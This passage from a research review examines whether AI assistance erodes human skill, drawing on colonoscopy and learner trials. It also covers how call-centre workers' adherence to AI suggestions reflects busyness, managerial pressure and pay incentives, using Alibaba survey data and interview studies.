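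Later evidence from Norway fits a temporary change better than a lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

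| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI-free days in the same months) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was clearly better or worse after using the AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterward, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, not adjusted for differences between patients. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any habit of waiting for the software had time to fade.

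The result for inexperienced doctors is less informative. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A hospital in Japan had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection did not decline in the rooms without it. Doctors who had found adenomas at high rates before the AI arrived continued to do so without it, which somewhat eases the concern about the best support workers. However, the study covers only one hospital, and three years of ordinary practice could have offset a loss of skill.

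### People who learn a task with AI

Most recent trials test learners instead of experts, and many find that people who had AI help do worse without it. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes two of the best-known trials. In Shen and Tamkin's trial of 52 software developers, those who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. In Bastani and colleagues' trial of nearly 1,000 high-school students, a GPT-4 tutor raised marks in maths practice by 48%, but the students who used it then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it.

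The developers were new to the library, so they can't have lost the skill of using it. They learned less of it than the control group did, which calls for a different remedy. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the maths tutor that guided students through problems removed most of the harm. It also warns that such experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

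Time spent on the task may explain part of the difference, since people who spend less time on something will probably remember less of it, with or without AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 people, those without AI spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks as those with it (11.4 minutes versus 5.9). Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%.

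Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a task that participants could already do. In the second of their three experiments, 585 people passed a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 more problems. About half had an AI that would give them the answer if they asked. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People who had had the AI solved 71% of them, and the control group solved 77%. (An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the AI had helped some weak participants past its screening.)

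People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The participants with AI had missed some practice, and some had probably stopped trying. Their pay didn't depend on right answers, and they could skip any problem. They seem more likely to have left the skill unused than to have lost it, and a support worker who could earn a bonus might try harder.

How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more able or more determined from the start. The people who had the AI and ignored it must have been, because they solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked without help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. People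 who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, but weaker solvers may have needed more help.

Some trials find that using AI does not harm later work without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants worked out the root cause of a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. The questions came straight after the task, so participants may have remembered the case rather than learned a skill they could apply to a new one.

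### Why the results differ

Feedback is one possible reason. A support worker who sends a suggestion sees the customer's reaction, often within a minute. An endoscopist can find out whether a spot the software marked was an adenoma, but never hears about an adenoma that both missed. The fractions experiment complicates this explanation, because everyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied the AI's answers made few mistakes of their own to learn from. A worker who gets feedback on a suggestion therefore learns whether the suggestion was good, but not whether their own idea would have worked.

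Starting skill probably matters too. A weak support worker can learn better diagnostic questions by using the tool, while a top performer has little to learn from it and more skill to lose. But beginners also stand to miss the most learning if the tool does the work that would have taught them, as the developers' quiz scores suggest. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the trials and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results suggest that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but no study has yet tested this directly by randomly assigning who does it.

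The tests also cover very different lengths of time. The consultants had up to three hours with ChatGPT and the fractions group had minutes, while the gains during outages appeared only after months. The short trials can't show whether repeated use would lead to learning after a slow start, as it may have for support workers, or turn a brief lapse of effort into a lasting one.

The outage analysis measures speed, while nearly all the other studies measure accuracy or knowledge, so its positive result and their negative results could both be true of the same worker. For example, someone who has picked up the tool's phrases will type faster when it is down, but may still be worse at working out why a payroll run failed.

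How often a worker follows AI suggestions is a poor guide to what that worker has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes a similar point about 10,419 users of a competitive programming website, some of whom also entered contests that ban AI. One programmer may use AI instead of practising and another to practise better, and their work with AI can look identical. Two support workers who each follow 40% of suggestions could differ in the same way.

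### A planned test without the tool

A contact centre could learn much more by switching the tool off on purpose than by studying accidental outages. It could do this for randomly chosen workers and shifts after one, three and six months of use, and compare those workers with others who had never had the tool. Experts could grade a sample of the replies so that the test covered quality as well as speed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something close to this for hospitals, where doctors would regularly practise without AI and hospitals would keep separate records of how well they do with and without it.

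Observing workers for several shifts in a row without the tool would show more than observing them for one. If they did badly on the first day but were back to normal by the third, they were only out of practice. If they were still struggling after a week, they had probably lost the skill or never had it, and their results from before the AI was introduced would show which.

The same test could help explain why quality fell among top performers. If their customers became more satisfied as soon as the tool was off, these workers would still have their skill, and the harm would come from having the tool on the screen or from following its suggestions. If quality stayed low, either they had lost some of their ability or the tool had never caused the decline.

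## What workers say about following AI suggestions

Chat logs and tests without the tool don't record why a worker followed a suggestion. Researchers can ask workers, but people misremember what they did and may not tell their employer everything. Most workers in Alibaba's survey said they tend to follow suggestions when they are busy, which doesn't match the trial's logs very well. Interviews at other call centres suggest that workers also follow prompts because their pay or standing with a manager can depend on it.

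### What Alibaba's workers reported

Five months after its trial, Alibaba surveyed workers anonymously through its internal messaging platform and received 834 valid responses. Ni and colleagues describe the respondents as workers who had the tool during the trial. But 19.1% reported more than two years in the job, and nobody in the trial could have had more than about a year and a half by then. Either people from outside the trial answered, or some respondents counted earlier jobs. The survey also missed anyone who had left since the trial.

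| What workers said | What the trial's logs show |
|---|---|
| 46.2% follow suggestions often or always | Average use was 28.7% of a worker's daily chats |
| 6.7% never follow them | About 18% of workers with access never used them |
| 66.9% tend to follow them at busy times, 8.8% at quiet times | Use fell by 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat a worker had open |
| 52.4% tend to follow them in complex cases, 28.2% in simple ones | Use was 0.8 points higher when a customer made contact for the first time |

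Ni and colleagues consider the answers about frequency broadly consistent with the logs. This is hard to judge because a worker who uses suggestions in three chats out of ten could call that "sometimes" or "often". The answer "never" is clearer, and far fewer people gave it than we would expect from the logs. Some non-users may have started using suggestions in five months, but non-users also have the least reason to fill in a survey about the tool.

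The answers about busy times differ more from the logs. The fall of 0.6 points per extra chat is tiny, but two thirds of respondents reported a rise. Workers who usually handled one more chat at a time before the trial also used the tool in a smaller share of their chats, by about 11 percentage points, after adjusting for their ratings and time in the job.

Both findings could be true. "Peak hours", the survey's wording, may mean a long queue of waiting customers rather than many open chats. Workers may also remember how many suggestions they sent rather than the share of chats they sent them in. A worker who uses the tool in 20% of ten chats in a quiet hour and 19% of 16 chats in a busy hour uses it twice in the quiet hour and about three times in the busy one. Habits may also have changed in the five months after the trial, or people may have given the answer that sounded reasonable for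 a tool that saves time.

### Why busy-time use is hard to interpret

Suppose one worker reads every suggestion carefully in quiet hours, but in busy hours checks only those that mention a sum of money. Another sends whatever appears without checking it once the queue builds up. Both would tick the box for busy times, and both could have the same adherence. The first worker is delegating sensibly, because each check keeps other customers waiting and only the least important checks are skipped. The second has stopped checking suggestions, even those that could cost a customer a refund.

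People seem to rely on advice more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, the weight they gave to an AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. But this measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice. Participants in a simulated queue run by Snyder and colleagues also used the algorithm more when they were busy, but according to the University of Michigan, they were reluctant to use its recommendations for quick decisions. So busy workers who follow more advice may still be thinking about it.

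The preference for following suggestions in complex cases is also ambiguous. The survey described these as cases that require reviewing the customer's history, which takes time to read. About three quarters of both top-ranked and low-ranked workers agreed that the tool helps them understand cases, so using it as a summary makes sense. But a wrong diagnosis is harder to spot in a complex case, so a worker who accepts the summary without opening the history takes a bigger risk than in a simple refund.

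### Top-ranked and low-ranked workers

Respondents reported their own performance rank, from one to five. Ni and colleagues compare the 93 people in the top rank with the 191 in the two lowest.

| Share who agreed that the tool... | Top rank | Two lowest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful to their work | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| improves their speed | 67.7% | 77.5% |
| improves the quality of their service | 61.3% | 66.5% |
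| helps them reply faster | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| makes their work easier | 66.6% | 66.0% |

Top-ranked workers were less enthusiastic on most questions, but the groups are small. The 8.8-point difference in helpfulness has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +21 points, so it could be due to chance. The two groups barely differ on whether the tool makes work easier, so a top performer may have a reason to use suggestions even if they don't help the customer. This may also have happened at the software company.

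Among top-ranked workers, 61% thought the tool improved the quality of their service and only 16% disagreed, even though the trial's estimates suggest that it lowered ratings among the best workers. These workers may be wrong about their own service, or the trial may have overstated the harm, since luck in the ranking could account for much of the estimated drop. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because the top rank contains 11% of respondents rather than a fifth, and Alibaba can't link anonymous answers to anyone's ratings.

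Of the 93 top-ranked workers, 35 left comments, and 18 of them (51%) raised concerns about accuracy. Ni and colleagues conclude that high performers used the tool more cautiously and often verified its output, which probably contributed to their lower use. The comments only weakly support this. Some top workers evidently doubt the tool, but that doesn't mean they check its output. People with complaints are also more likely to comment, the published results include no matching figure for low-ranked workers, and none of the multiple-choice questions covered checking. The trial's logs gave no clear sign that top workers checked more carefully either.

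### Relying on one feature and ignoring another

Interviews can show how workers check the AI's output, which Alibaba's survey doesn't. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. The workers' AI assistant transcribes calls live, fills in forms and labels the customer's emotions.

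Workers relied on some of these features much more than others. One used the transcript to find addresses that customers had given earlier in the call and said he couldn't do without it. Another checked the address the AI entered on the form, because the software uses it to choose the supply unit that gets the job, and warned that accepting the default would cause "many errors". Most ignored the emotion labels, which they thought marked loud voices as angry. An overall adherence rate would average heavy reliance on one feature with almost none on another, even though both might be appropriate.

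The form also made corrections tedious. Clicking the address field reopened the AI's window, where workers had to make their changes. When rejecting a suggestion takes more steps than accepting it, some people will presumably accept suggestions they doubt. Qin and colleagues interviewed workers at a single site and had no logs to compare the interviews with. Three of the researchers also worked for the power company, which may have made some workers careful about what they said.

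### When managers expect workers to comply

Some workers have little choice about following AI suggestions. *Major Themes and Findings*, a study by the non-profit Partnership on AI, includes interviews with customer service workers in India whose software suggested solutions and warned them when a call was becoming heated. Some employers told workers that the prompts were optional. Others expected workers to follow them except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances, and some workers' performance assessments depended on compliance. Workers in both groups described prompts they thought were wrong, but those who could use their own judgment felt more in control of the quality of their service.

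The Communications Workers of America, a union, reports something similar in the United States. Its 2023 comments to the Senate (Salaam, *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*) describe tools that measure how closely workers follow call scripts and alert managers to problems as they happen. Members told the union that the prompts often recommend wrong solutions, some of them against company policy, so a worker can face discipline for following a bad prompt but also takes a risk by ignoring it.

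The union has an interest in reporting harm, but its survey of nearly 3,000 members, carried out with Cornell and McMaster universities, had mixed results. Most respondents said that automated feedback increased their stress, but tools that helped them find product and customer information were associated with higher job satisfaction.

Mandatory scripts produce the same conflict without AI. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. One worker at the British telecoms company BT knew nearly all the processes by heart but still had to follow the script, which made calls longer while managers wanted them shorter. For a worker like this, high adherence doesn't measure trust. Such a rule would also hide differences in skill, because experts and beginners would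 have to follow the same prompts.

(Call centres often use the word "adherence" for something else. When a BT worker complained that his adherence suffered if he took a break at 10:01 instead of 10:00, he meant that he had departed from his timetable. A manager who reports 96% adherence may not be talking about AI suggestions at all.)

These studies show that some employers track or reward compliance, but not how many do. Dencik and colleagues recruited partly through unions and personal contacts, so their sample may have included a higher share of dissatisfied workers than average. There is no sign that Alibaba strictly required workers to use its tool, and some never did. The Alibaba study's published survey questions don't cover managers or pay, so workers may still have faced weaker forms of pressure.

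### Pay that depends on an AI's score

Employers can also influence what workers say by scoring it. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of respondents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that rates a call's emotional tone. Union representatives at eight call centres told the researchers that these scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%.

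Workers often can't see how the software calculates their scores, and many managers don't seem to understand it well either. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. Workers felt less negative about the scoring where they could easily challenge it and a manager could correct mistakes.

These scores measure how a call sounds, not whether the worker follows suggestions, but they could still affect adherence. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) describes AI assistants in American call centres that monitor workers' performance and suggest what they should say. A worker who doesn't know the scoring rules might reasonably guess that using the software's wording will earn a better score. This is a guess about workers' reasoning, though a call centre worker in the Philippines said something similar when he told the news outlet Rest of World that his AI "co-pilot" was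 helpful but that "I have to please the AI". His calls could last no more than five to seven minutes, and he took as many before lunch as he used to take in a whole shift.

### How speed bonuses can make distrustful workers follow advice

Pay can change whether workers follow advice (adherence) without changing how good they believe it is (trust). Suppose a skilled worker solves 90% of chats alone and correctly believes that following the tool would solve only 80%, but following it is faster. The company pays a bonus of 20 cents per chat and deducts a dollar for each unsolved chat it traces to the worker.

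| Per hour | Writes own replies | Follows suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Chats finished | 10 | 12 |
| Problems solved | 9 | 9.6 |
| Problems left unsolved | 1 | 2.4 |
| Bonus if the company traces one failure in five | $1.80 | $1.92 |
| Bonus if the company traces half of failures | $1.50 | $1.20 |

With these invented figures, the worker benefits more from following suggestions as long as the company traces fewer than about 29% of failures. The worker already knows how accurate the tool is, so a warning about its accuracy would change nothing. When the worker's own reply would have solved the customer's problem, following the suggestion is over-reliance, but the worker has chosen it knowingly. The company may not notice, since problems solved per hour go up.

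A weak worker who solves only 65% of chats alone doesn't have to choose between speed and quality, because following the tool is both faster and better for customers. The same bonus can therefore encourage weak workers to follow the tool when they should, while lowering the quality of strong workers' chats.

Pressure to work fast on a real job can be stronger than an incentive of a few cents. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues about an older coworker who tended to listen to the customer before starting work. This took him longer, he missed his targets, and the company eventually managed him out. The best workers at the software company similarly asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, so a speed target can penalise a habit that makes a worker good.

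A constant bonus explains high adherence more easily than rising adherence. It could explain a rise over several months only if workers gradually learned that following suggestions earns them more, or if the company raised its targets. Employers could test the bonus's effect by paying randomly chosen teams for problems that stay solved instead of for chats per hour, without changing the tool. If skilled workers in those teams then followed fewer suggestions and their customers came back with the same problems less often, much of their earlier adherence would have come from the bonus.
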